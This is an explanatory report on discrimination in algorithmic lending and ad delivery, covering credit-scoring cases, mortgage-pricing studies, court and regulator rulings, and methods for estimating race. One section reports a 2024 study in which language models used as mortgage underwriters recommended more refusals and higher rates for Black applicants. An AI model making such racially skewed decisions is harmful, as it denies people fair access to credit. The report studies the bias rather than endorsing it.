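The profit figures are based on the assumption that Upstart's existing predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew was false. Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would gain directly from either model, while its partners might lose.

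The monitor considered Model 2 a likely viable replacement because its error fell within the range in which Upstart's own model might perform. Model 4's error fell outside that range. In a separate trial, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than the baseline on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This suggests that small performance losses in testing may disappear once a model is in use, although the researchers chose the alternative's variables using some of the later data.

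Upstart disagreed. It compares the accuracy of two models directly, and it argued that investors who buy its loans are very sensitive to lost accuracy. Relman Colfax (2024) ended the project without resolving the question, though Upstart had adopted nearly all its other recommendations. The monitor's concern is serious because developers tune a model to score as well as possible on a chosen measure, so almost any alternative will look slightly worse on it. If the law lets lenders reject any alternative with a measured loss of accuracy, they will rarely have to adopt a fairer model, however diligently they search for one.

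Upstart prefers to compare its model with older methods. In a 2022 analysis, it said the model approved 35% more Black borrowers than a traditional model with six inputs, at interest rates 29% lower. The model also approved 44% more applicants overall. If both sets of figures are right, Black borrowers gained from the new model, but less than borrowers in general. Upstart's current *Fair lending* page, from 2026, describes continuous fairness tests and a search for less discriminatory models, but it does not specify how much accuracy the company would give up for one.

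### Where people shopped

In autumn 2008 Kevin Johnson, who ran a public relations firm in Atlanta, returned from his honeymoon to find that American Express had cut his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. According to ABC News' *'GMA' Gets Answers*, the company wrote that other customers who used their cards where he had recently shopped "have a poor repayment history with American Express". Johnson had a credit score of 764 out of 850 and said he had never paid late.

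Two days after ABC broadcast the story, American Express stopped using shopping patterns. *'GMA' Gets Answers* (Cuomo and Shaylor, 2009) reports the company's claims that these patterns had been only a contributing factor and that it had never kept a blacklist of shops. The company would not tell customers whether particular shops had counted against them. The method resembles scoring by college default rate, because it judges one person by the conduct of others who went to the same place. Since people tend to shop near home, it could also bring back the effect of scoring by postcode. Nobody outside the company had the data to check whether the method disadvantaged Black customers more than others.

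CompuCredit marketed cards to people with poor credit. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company reviewed how customers used one of its cards and cut their limits for certain uses, including taking out cash, which its own advertising had promoted. Businesses that counted against customers included bars, pawn shops, tyre repairers, massage parlours and marriage counsellors, according to a list from *Wired* in CEI's *Buy Amway Products, Get Drink, Play Pool*.

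CompuCredit's lawyer told *BusinessWeek* that such models were common in the industry, as quoted by the blog Hitched (2008). The company settled that December, agreeing to credit customers more than $114 million, according to the FTC (2008). Most of the case was about hidden fees, and the agency charged CompuCredit with deception, not discrimination. Yet marital status is a protected trait in US credit law, and a payment to a marriage counsellor is strong evidence of it. The settlement required clearer disclosure, so it left open whether a lender could lawfully use such a model after disclosing it.

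Congress asked the Federal Reserve how common the practice was. The Fed surveyed card issuers, and its 2010 report confirmed that some of the largest had used such scoring, according to the Center for Responsible Lending's *CRL Comments On "Report to the Congress* (2010). The report also found that minority cardholders were more likely than white ones to have their limits cut, according to Consumerist's *Credit Cards Limits Reduced Based On What You Bought* (2010). That comparison seems to cover cuts made for any reason, so it cannot show how much the shopping data contributed to the difference.

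An online shop can learn something about a customer's credit risk before the customer buys anything. Berg, Burg and colleagues studied about 270,000 purchases from a German furniture retailer that let customers pay after delivery (*On the Rise of FinTechs*, 2020). They used ten details that almost any website can record, including device type, email provider, time of day and whether the customer typed in lower case.

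They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen customer who paid. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The ten details alone reached 69.6%, slightly above the 68.3% for a German credit bureau's score, and combining the two gave 73.6%. About 1.8% of customers with Android phones defaulted, compared with 1.1% of those with iPhones.

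These details also worked for customers with no credit bureau score, so they could help people whom lenders now refuse because they have no credit record. But a phone is informative partly because richer people buy more expensive ones, and income differs between ethnic groups. The study did not measure the effect on these groups. It also dates from 2015 and 2016, and some of the signals would probably weaken once customers knew that lenders used them, since switching to another email provider, for example, is free.

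### Sex, language and age as scoring factors

In March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided a case about a credit scoring system that used protected traits directly. Svea Ekonomi, a credit company, had refused to finance a man's online purchase in 2015. Its system awarded points for sex, first language, age and place of residence, based on how often people in each group had failed to pay. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers scored lower than Swedish speakers.

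The applicant had no record of missed payments, and the company had not looked at his income or assets. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found direct discrimination, prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

The statistics may well have been accurate. The tribunal objected to replacing an assessment of the man's own finances with the payment records of people who shared his traits. College default rates and shop-based scoring are open to the same objection, but a college or a shop is not itself a protected trait, so challengers usually have to prove an unequal effect. In this case the scoring table itself included protected traits. The man also did not need to belong to a disadvantaged minority; as a Finnish speaker, he was part of Finland's large majority.

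### Two limits in one marriage

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Apple and Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

The regulator's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. The regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in New York State and found that men and women with similar credit records generally had similar outcomes. For the people who had complained, the bank could cite differences in income, debt, missed payments or length of credit history.

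Goldman Sachs assessed each spouse separately, as US law allows, although many couples had assumed that shared money meant equal credit. Spouses with joint finances can have very different credit histories. If one holds a credit card and the other is only an authorised user on it, the holder usually builds the stronger history. The regulator did criticise poor explanations and customer service. Apple has since let two people co-own an account.

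The inquiry addressed a narrower question than the public had asked. It compared men and women with similar credit records, which could show whether the bank treated similar applicants alike, but not whether the records themselves disadvantage women, for instance because husbands more often open the family's accounts. Such a disadvantage would be a reason to change how credit histories are built, but it would not mean that the Apple Card model had assessed them incorrectly.

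### Three explanations of a gap

When one group pays more for credit or is refused it more often, the model or the lender may be treating the group worse than its risk justifies. The lender may instead have worse information about the group, or the group's members may have less money and so be more likely to default. Repayment records can help distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies.

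| Explanation | Evidence to look for | What would narrow the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias in the model or the pricing | Members repay more often than others with the same score, or pay more at the same risk | Correcting the model or the price |
| Worse information | The score is right on average for the group but separates good risks from bad ones poorly | More or better data about its members |
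| Real differences in income and wealth | The score works equally well for every group, but average risk differs | Higher incomes and savings, or a lender that accepts more risk |

The explanations often overlap. A group that lenders refused for decades will have fewer assets and shorter credit histories today.

In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) accounted for differences in default risk by using the fees that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge lenders. These two companies, which back most ordinary American mortgages, take over the risk of default and set their fees by a grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the home's value. The lender pays the same for default risk on two borrowers in the same cell, so default risk cannot justify charging one of them more.

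Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid higher rates. A 2019 version of the paper put the difference at 0.079 percentage points for home purchases and 0.036 for refinancing. On a $200,000 home purchase loan, that comes to about $158 a year. The final version estimates the total cost to minority borrowers, including those with government-insured loans, at more than $450 million a year.

In the earlier version of the paper, disparities among algorithmic lenders were about 40% smaller than among traditional lenders. In the published version, they were similar for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only for government-insured loans. Moving the application online therefore did not reliably remove the gap. A pricing system can produce such a gap without misjudging anyone's risk if it charges more to people who are less likely to compare offers.

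Researchers also dispute whether the interest rate is the right price to compare. A borrower can pay an upfront fee, known as *points*, to get a lower rate. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo examined rates, points and other fees on government-insured loans in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021). Minority borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and the two differences cancelled out. Lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, and minority borrowers more often chose to pay less upfront, perhaps because they had less cash. That would move much of the gap in these loans from the first row of the table to the third.

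Mortgage refusals have prompted a similar argument. For *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), The Markup analysed more than two million applications for conventional home loans made in 2019. It controlled for 17 factors, including income, debt and loan size, and compared each minority group with similar white applicants.

| Applicants | How much more likely lenders were to refuse them |
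| --- | --- |
| Black | 80% |
| Native American | 70% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 50% |
| Latino | 40% |

These percentages come from a logistic regression, so they describe odds. If a white applicant has a 5% chance of refusal, a similar Black applicant with 80% higher odds has a chance of about 8.7%.

The American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association objected that The Markup's analysis left out credit scores. The Markup could not include them because the government removes them from the public data, and the industry had opposed releasing more data. Trade groups also complained that the analysis gave a partial picture of lending because it left out government-insured loans. The objection about credit scores is stronger, because average scores differ by race and leaving them out makes the unexplained gap look larger.

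*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), by Bhutta, Hizmo and Daniel Ringo, uses the confidential records, including credit scores and the recommendations of lenders' automated systems. It reports that recorded risk factors explained most of the difference in refusals, leaving a gap of one to two percentage points. Some of that gap came from risk factors available to the automated systems but not to the researchers. This is good evidence that unequal treatment by loan officers plays a limited part today. But the study treats a credit score as a legitimate reason for refusal, so it cannot show whether the score is equally informative for everyone.

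Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson studied that question in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), using credit records for about 50 million Americans. To see why noise matters, suppose half the people in each of two groups have a 2% chance of default and the other half have a 14% chance, and a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is below 6%.

In one group, full credit files let the lender identify the safe half perfectly, so it approves that half. In the other, files are thin and the score puts people in the right half only 60% of the time. The people it labels safe have an average risk of 6.8% (60% of them at 2% and 40% at 14%), which is too high for the lender, so it refuses the whole group. The two groups are equally creditworthy, and the score is right on average for both.

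Real scores differ much less than this. Blattner and Nelson found them 5% to 10% less accurate for minority and low-income borrowers. The main cause was sparse information in the credit files, not the design of the scoring model, so giving the model borrowers' race would have helped little. They estimated that making the scores equally precise across groups would cut the disparity in mortgage approvals by about half. That figure depends on their model of how lenders behave, but it suggests removing variables can be the wrong remedy. People with thin files need lenders to know more about them, such as whether they pay their rent on time. In July 2025 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac said lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, a newer score that counts rent payments when landlords report them.

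More powerful prediction methods can benefit some groups more than others. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used data on more than nine million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to compare two ways of predicting defaults. One was logistic regression, and the other was a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. The random forest was more accurate overall, but it lowered the predicted risk for roughly 65% of white and Asian borrowers and only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

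The random forest might have inferred people's race from other data, or it might have captured more complicated links between finances and default. The researchers attribute most of the change to the second cause. In their simulated market, machine learning slightly increased the number of people who could get loans and slightly narrowed the racial gap in approvals, but widened the racial gap in interest rates. Borrowers benefit if they would otherwise have been refused a loan, though some who would have got a cheap one may pay more. Upstart's own figures show a similar pattern, with gains for every group it reported but smaller ones for Black borrowers. The study tested one method on old loans, so its results don't show how any current lender's model behaves.

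Differences in wealth would remain even if every score were equally accurate. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, the median white family had about $285,000 in wealth, compared with about $45,000 for the median Black family. Savings let people keep up their payments through illness or unemployment, so a model with no proxy for race and equally good data on everyone would still give the two groups different average scores. Lenders would have to offset some of that difference to satisfy some fairness metrics, but not others.

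### Language models as underwriters

A lender can now assess applications with a general-purpose language model, which needs no repayment data from that lender. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues took real mortgage applications, varied only the applicant's race and credit score, and asked models from three companies whether to approve each loan and at what rate.

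The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical applications. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same rate. The gaps were widest for applicants with low scores. Because the applications were otherwise the same, hidden differences in income or wealth can't explain these gaps, as they might in the mortgage studies.

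Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap. Such an easy fix is encouraging, but it also shows how much the outcome can depend on one line of instructions. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are now several generations old, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current systems. The test also did not show that any lender was using a language model in this way.

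A lender normally leaves race out of the application, but the form might still list Howard University as the applicant's college. An instruction to ignore race would then work only if the model also ignored what the college suggests about the applicant's race.

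## How courts and regulators have ruled

The main American rulings on ad delivery came before any trial. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether the conduct would be unlawful. The judges therefore decided which claims could go ahead, but made no findings about what Facebook's software does. Equality bodies in Europe have weighed evidence and found discrimination, but they cannot enforce their findings.

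### Whether a platform answers for its own delivery

In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of breaking the Fair Housing Act. HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* covers ad delivery, which Facebook alone controls, as well as ad targeting. Much of it concerns the targeting tools, one of which let an advertiser exclude a neighbourhood by drawing a red line around it on a map.

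The allegations about delivery were more novel. HUD alleged that Facebook considered sex, and close proxies for other protected traits, when it decided who saw an ad and how much to charge for each showing. The proxies included the pages people visited, their purchases and where they went during the day. An advertiser who wanted a mixed audience might not get one, because the system generally would not show an ad to people it predicted would ignore it, even if the advertiser specifically asked to reach them.

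In its charge, HUD argued that Facebook grouped people by the pages they liked and presumed that each group shared an interest in housing ads, and that this worked just like an advertiser choosing people by a protected trait. HUD did not allege that Facebook had meant to discriminate. It also did not seem to rely on disparate impact, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD files FHA action against Facebook alleging discriminatory advertising practices* (2019). If a court had accepted HUD's argument, HUD might have won without proving intent or going through the usual inquiry into business justification. No court ruled on it. Facebook said that talks had broken down because HUD insisted on access to user data without adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *HUD files charges against Facebook over ad discrimination* (2019). The government and the company settled in 2022.

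Samantha Liapes, aged 48, had no life insurance and wanted to see ads for it on Facebook. One insurer's ad went only to people aged 25 to 45, and another went only to men aged 30 to 49. She sued Facebook in a class action under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate by sex or age. Except in disability cases, the Act covers only intentional discrimination. The trial judge dismissed her claim on the ground that Facebook's tools were neutral.

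In September 2023, the California Court of Appeal reversed a lower court's ruling for Facebook in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* Liapes alleged that Facebook's ad delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and gender even when the advertiser had set no limit on either. The court held that a system that expressly uses those traits to decide who sees an ad is not neutral, so she had alleged intentional discrimination. Facebook's aim of making ads relevant and earning more money did not change this. The court compared the case to an earlier one about a car wash that gave women a discount. A business may give a discount to customers who bring a coupon, because anyone can bring one, but not to customers because they are women.

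This reasoning depends on which data the algorithm uses. If Facebook removed age and gender and the audiences stayed skewed, as happened with Special Ad Audiences, a claimant would find it much harder to show intent.

Facebook's other defence was Section 230, a 1996 federal law under which a platform is not treated as the publisher of content provided by others. The law does not protect content that the platform helps to develop. The court relied on a 2008 federal case about Roommates.com, a site that made users state the sex and sexual orientation of the tenants they wanted, then used the answers to decide who saw which listings. Facebook likewise made users disclose their age and gender and used both to distribute ads. Facebook argued that its tools were neutral and that advertisers made any unlawful choices, but the court did not consider a system built around unlawful criteria to be a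 neutral tool.

A federal appeals court had taken a similar view three months earlier in *Vargas v. Facebook*, a case about housing ads. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal, MediaPost reported in *Supreme Court Turns Away Meta In Battle Over Housing Ads*.

Goldman (2023) criticizes the California ruling in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, objecting that the court treated the choice of an ad's audience like a retail sale and disregarded insurers' routine pricing of life insurance by age and gender. An insurer that is allowed to charge older customers more has a reason to advertise to younger ones, but that doesn't explain why it would hide the ad from women, who usually pay less than men for life insurance.

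ICLE (2023), a law and economics research centre, argued that with so many users, advertisers and auctions, some correlation between ad delivery and protected traits is inevitable even if nobody excludes anyone. It feared that platforms would face lawsuits over correlation alone. The court had required more than correlation, treating skewed delivery only as supporting evidence for the claim that Facebook used age and gender directly. But a claimant can make that claim without seeing the algorithm, and a class action is expensive to defend even if the defendant wins.

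In January 2024 California's Supreme Court refused to review the decision, so the case could go back to the trial court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Denied Review for Alleged Discriminatory Ad Algorithms* (2024). The refusal is the latest step listed on the case page of Outten & Golden, one of the firms representing Liapes.

Race is harder to fit into this argument because Facebook does not ask users for it. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., sued Meta after the audit by Imana and colleagues. The *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of steering for-profit college ads towards Black users, and alleges that it acts on users' actual or perceived race, or on proxies for it. The suit relies on the city's Human Rights Act and on a consumer protection law that lets public interest groups sue on consumers' behalf.

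In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia rejected every argument Meta made for dismissing the case in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*.

| Meta's argument | The court's answer |
| --- | --- |
| The centre has not identified the consumers it represents | Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the city are a specific enough class |
| The relevant rule is the one on discriminatory ads, which Meta has not broken | That rule covers ads indicating that a business will refuse someone, not decisions about who sees an ad |
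| The complaint shows neither intent nor an unjustified disparate impact | It connects a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, to a disparity |
| Meta's statements about its ads are not misleading | Consumers need not have been misled, and promising relevant ads while steering them by race could be deceptive |
| Section 230 protects Meta | The alleged harm comes from Meta's steering, not from what the ads say |

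The California court had treated Meta as a co-author of ads in its Section 230 analysis, but this judge did not need to. The centre did not object to what the colleges' ads said. She held that although the steering depended on there being ads, this was not enough to make the harm originate in someone else's content. Her reasoning fits ad delivery better than the California court's, because showing an ad to one person and not another does not change its content. It would be less help to someone harmed by the arrest ads that Sweeney found, because much of that harm comes from the wording.

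David Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the case against Meta, argues that it offers a model for other states. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025) writes that the court accepted claims of both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. The order lets the whole claim proceed, but it gives detailed reasons only on disparate impact and does not examine how Meta might justify the practice. The case was still pending when Brody wrote in November 2025, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists it as ongoing.

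### Whether a skewed audience is enough

Under California's Unruh Act, a disparity can be evidence of intentional discrimination but is not enough on its own. The D.C. court required a causal link between the disparity and an identifiable practice. Such a link is fairly easy to allege, but proving it at trial may require records that only the platform holds.

European equality law eases this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove there was none. A defendant accused of indirect discrimination can also justify the practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A claimant can therefore win with evidence that leaves the cause of a skew uncertain, if the company that could explain the skew fails to do so.

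Global Witness supplied evidence of this kind from a UK test in which it asked Facebook to aim for clicks among adults in the country, with no other restriction. Besides the mechanic and nursery nurse ads, it ran one for pilots, which was shown to an audience that was 75% men, and one for psychologists, which was shown to an audience that was 77% women. It later ran similar tests in other countries, including France and the Netherlands.

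The tests could not separate the effect of predicted interest from that of competition between advertisers. They are also weak evidence of how large the skew is across all job ads on Facebook, because the group chose occupations with strong stereotypes. A few very lopsided ads were enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, although an auditor would want many more.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights applied this approach in February 2025 and found that Meta had not rebutted the presumption. France's *Défenseur des droits*, an independent official who handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion that October. It recommended that Meta deliver job ads without discriminating and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta said it was considering its options.

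Neither body can fine Meta or order it to change its software. If someone sues, a court may still take their decisions into account as an expert reading of the law. The *Défenseur des droits* can also submit its views to a court and publish a special report when a company ignores its recommendations.

Meta's best argument in any of these cases is the relevance defence. Brody answers it with two US Supreme Court rulings on racial segregation in trains. In 1941 a railway defended unequal service on the grounds that few Black passengers wanted first-class seats. The court ruled that low demand cannot justify denying an individual equal treatment, and in 1950 it applied the same principle to dining cars. On this view, proving that most women ignore ads for mechanic jobs would not help Meta, because a woman who wants such a job has her own right to equal treatment.

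The comparison is persuasive in principle but has a weak point. The railway refused passengers a service they had asked for, whereas Facebook users don't ask for particular ads. The platform must choose among many ads for each slot, so users always miss some. The railway rulings also rest on a transport statute that does not cover advertising. They undermine the claim that accurate averages settle the matter, but they don't provide a way to choose which ads to show.

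### Whether disparate impact still counts in US lending

Federal policy on credit has moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies, through Executive Order 14281, to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules and to begin removing them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement before it finished changing the regulation, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

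In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had said that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The new rule deletes that language and states that the Act does not recognise disparate impact. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

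The Bureau's argument, as Financial Services Perspectives (2026) summarises it, is about the wording of the credit statute, which contains no language about effects. The Bureau also points out that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but has never decided whether the credit statute allows them. The old regulation relied on the legislative history, meaning the record of what lawmakers said while passing the law, and the Bureau considers that too weak a basis for a whole form of liability.

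NCLC replies that the Bureau is rejecting 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators, including the Bureau's own position under the previous three administrations. The claim about regulators is well supported, but the courts have been less definite. In *Garcia v. Johanns* (2006), for example, a federal appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that the credit statute allows disparate impact claims, then ruled against the claimants.

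A court could still side with the critics. Since 2024 federal judges have had to interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to the agencies that enforce them. That weakens the Bureau's new reading, as it would have weakened the old one. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether the courts will agree with the Bureau, and the opponents' lawsuit against the rule may provide an answer.

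Mortgages remain open to disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The rule matters most for credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some business loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). This group includes Upstart's personal loans and the student loan refinancing that SouthEast Bank and Earnest offered. A federal regulator that adopts the Bureau's reading could no longer object to a lender's use of college default rates merely because it excludes more Black graduates. The regulator would have to show that the lender chose the rates as a proxy for race.

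Intent is difficult to prove when a model has learned the proxy without anyone choosing it. Disparate-impact liability gave lenders a reason to test their models. Without it, a lender that never tests its model would have less evidence against it in its files than one that finds a disparity and leaves it alone.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit to focus on statements of intent to discriminate. This probably makes it harder to challenge a lender who keeps an online ad from certain groups, since people who never see an ad have received no statement. The rule also restricts *special purpose credit programmes*, which let lenders offer credit to groups that have struggled to get it. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for one, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. In Barocas and Selbst's terms,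 the Bureau has sided with anticlassification, removing both a tool against practices that unintentionally burden a group and a way of deliberately helping that group.

The federal rule does not change state law. Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest in July 2025, three months after the executive order, and New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. A national lender that wants to use one model everywhere may therefore have to keep testing for disparities, although a lender operating only in states without such laws would not.

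### How European law treats scores and inferences

European law regulates both the use of personal data and the unequal treatment that may result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over automated decisions about them, even if they can't show discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice has applied those rights to credit scores in two cases.

The first case involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general description of the method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

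The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly serious effect. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes such a decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on to decide whether to offer a contract. Otherwise neither company would have to answer to the applicant, because the lender would not know how the bureau had calculated the score, and the bureau could say that it had not refused anyone.

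Such scoring is lawful only if the contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law permits it with suitable safeguards. The ruling does not settle how much influence a score must have for the restriction to apply. It may not apply to a lender that treats a low score as one consideration among several and has an employee who often departs from it. It probably does apply if staff simply approve what the software recommends.

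The other case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer a poor risk. In February 2025 the court ruled that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of how their data led to the result. Telling applicants how far a different income or payment record would have changed the outcome might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula is not. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must submit them to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

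Earnest's applicants would have learned from such an explanation that their college had counted against them, but not that the same factor penalised Black applicants more often.

The GDPR also sets stricter rules for certain sensitive information, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Companies may process it only under a specific exception, such as explicit consent. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to publish declarations naming their spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but together with the official's name it can reveal the official's sexual orientation. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information from which someone can deduce a sensitive trait receives the same protection as the trait.

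Taken literally, the ruling could cover much of the data that advertising platforms hold, most obviously Facebook's "ethnic affinity" labels. A list of shops or a postcode can also indicate ethnic origin, though often only weakly, and the ruling does not specify how reliable an inference must be. A strict reading would bring almost every large dataset under the sensitive-data rules. This matters for advertising because the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from targeting ads by profiling people with sensitive data. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so neither law's sensitive-data rules would have prevented the skew that Global Witness found.

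In equality law, the court has also recognised discrimination by association. CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company, mounted its meters about six metres up in a mainly Roma district, where it said tampering was common, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. A non-Roma shopkeeper in the district complained that she could not read her meter. In 2015, the court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours (case C-83/14).

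The case resembles redlining by postcode. The court said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to show it had no less harmful way of preventing theft. A user mislabelled by an ad platform could make a similar argument, but she would first have to find out what the platform had inferred.

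The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when its purpose is to detect fraud. Developers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. They must also document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Software intended to place targeted job ads is also high-risk, though Meta could argue that its delivery system has a more general purpose.

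These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act does not specify which fairness metric a developer should use or how large a disparity is acceptable. To check for ethnic bias, a lender must know or estimate its applicants' ethnic origin, which most European lenders do not record.

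## Estimating race and gender when nobody records them

American mortgage lenders record applicants' race because federal law requires it, but other lenders and most online platforms do not. Anyone testing a car loan or a job ad for racial discrimination therefore usually has to estimate race from other data, such as names and addresses. Errors in those estimates can make the measured gap between racial groups too large or make it disappear.

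### What companies may collect

Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages. As Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, a lender may invite applicants to state it voluntarily if it uses the answer only to check compliance and not in its decision. But many people skip voluntary questions. About a third of applicants on the US health insurance marketplaces leave the questions on race and ethnicity blank, according to the research institute RAND, and they may differ from those who answer. US law also requires lenders to ask small-business owners about their race and sex, but the first compliance date is 1 January 2028, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*.

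Platforms face no such ban. Many choose not to ask users for their race or gender because of privacy concerns and possible misuse of the data, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024).

In the EU, the GDPR's rules on sensitive data restrict tests for ethnic bias, whether a company records ethnic origin or estimates it. Tests for sex discrimination are easier to run lawfully, because those rules do not cover sex. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems, including credit-scoring software, use sensitive data to find and correct bias if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. An outside auditor probably cannot rely on that exception.

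### From a surname and an address to a probability

The standard American method for estimating race is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who shares a person's surname, taken from a census list, and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race given surname and place) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(place given race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the share of a racial group's national population that lives in that place. The analyst multiplies the two terms for each race, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. Here is the calculation for a surname that Black and white people hold in equal numbers, with other groups left out.

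| Step | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people with this surname | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the group's national population living in this neighbourhood | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Product | 0.010% | 0.005% |
| Estimated probability | 67% | 33% |

The neighbourhood may still be mostly white. If the country has five white residents for every Black one, roughly the US ratio, then 0.01% of the white population is two and a half times as many people as 0.02% of the Black population. The estimate leans towards "Black" anyway, because the surname is unusually common among Black people and the neighbourhood has a higher share of Black residents than average.

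The formula assumes that, within each race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This assumption fails if, for example, most Black families with a certain surname live in Louisiana and the white families who share it live in New England. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a correction by Greengard and Gelman, who use state voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place.

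In *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity*, the CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applicants who had reported their race and found that the estimates correlated highly with the applicants' answers. Estimates that correlate highly with reported race can still produce many wrong labels. Imana and colleagues applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters and labelled everyone whose probability for one race passed 50%. Half of the people labelled Black were not Black, and about 18% of those labelled white were not white.

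Companies usually infer gender from first names, as LinkedIn does. This method leaves out nonbinary people. Airbnb has people judge users' race from their names and photos. This suits Airbnb's purpose because hosts who discriminate also react to names and photos, but it does not reveal how users identify.

### Cut-offs and weights

The person in the example has a 67% chance of being Black and a 33% chance of being white. An analyst who assigns a race only when its probability is at least 80% drops this person from the count. Weighting by probability instead counts them as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one. An approved loan then adds two-thirds of an approval to the Black total and one-third to the white total.

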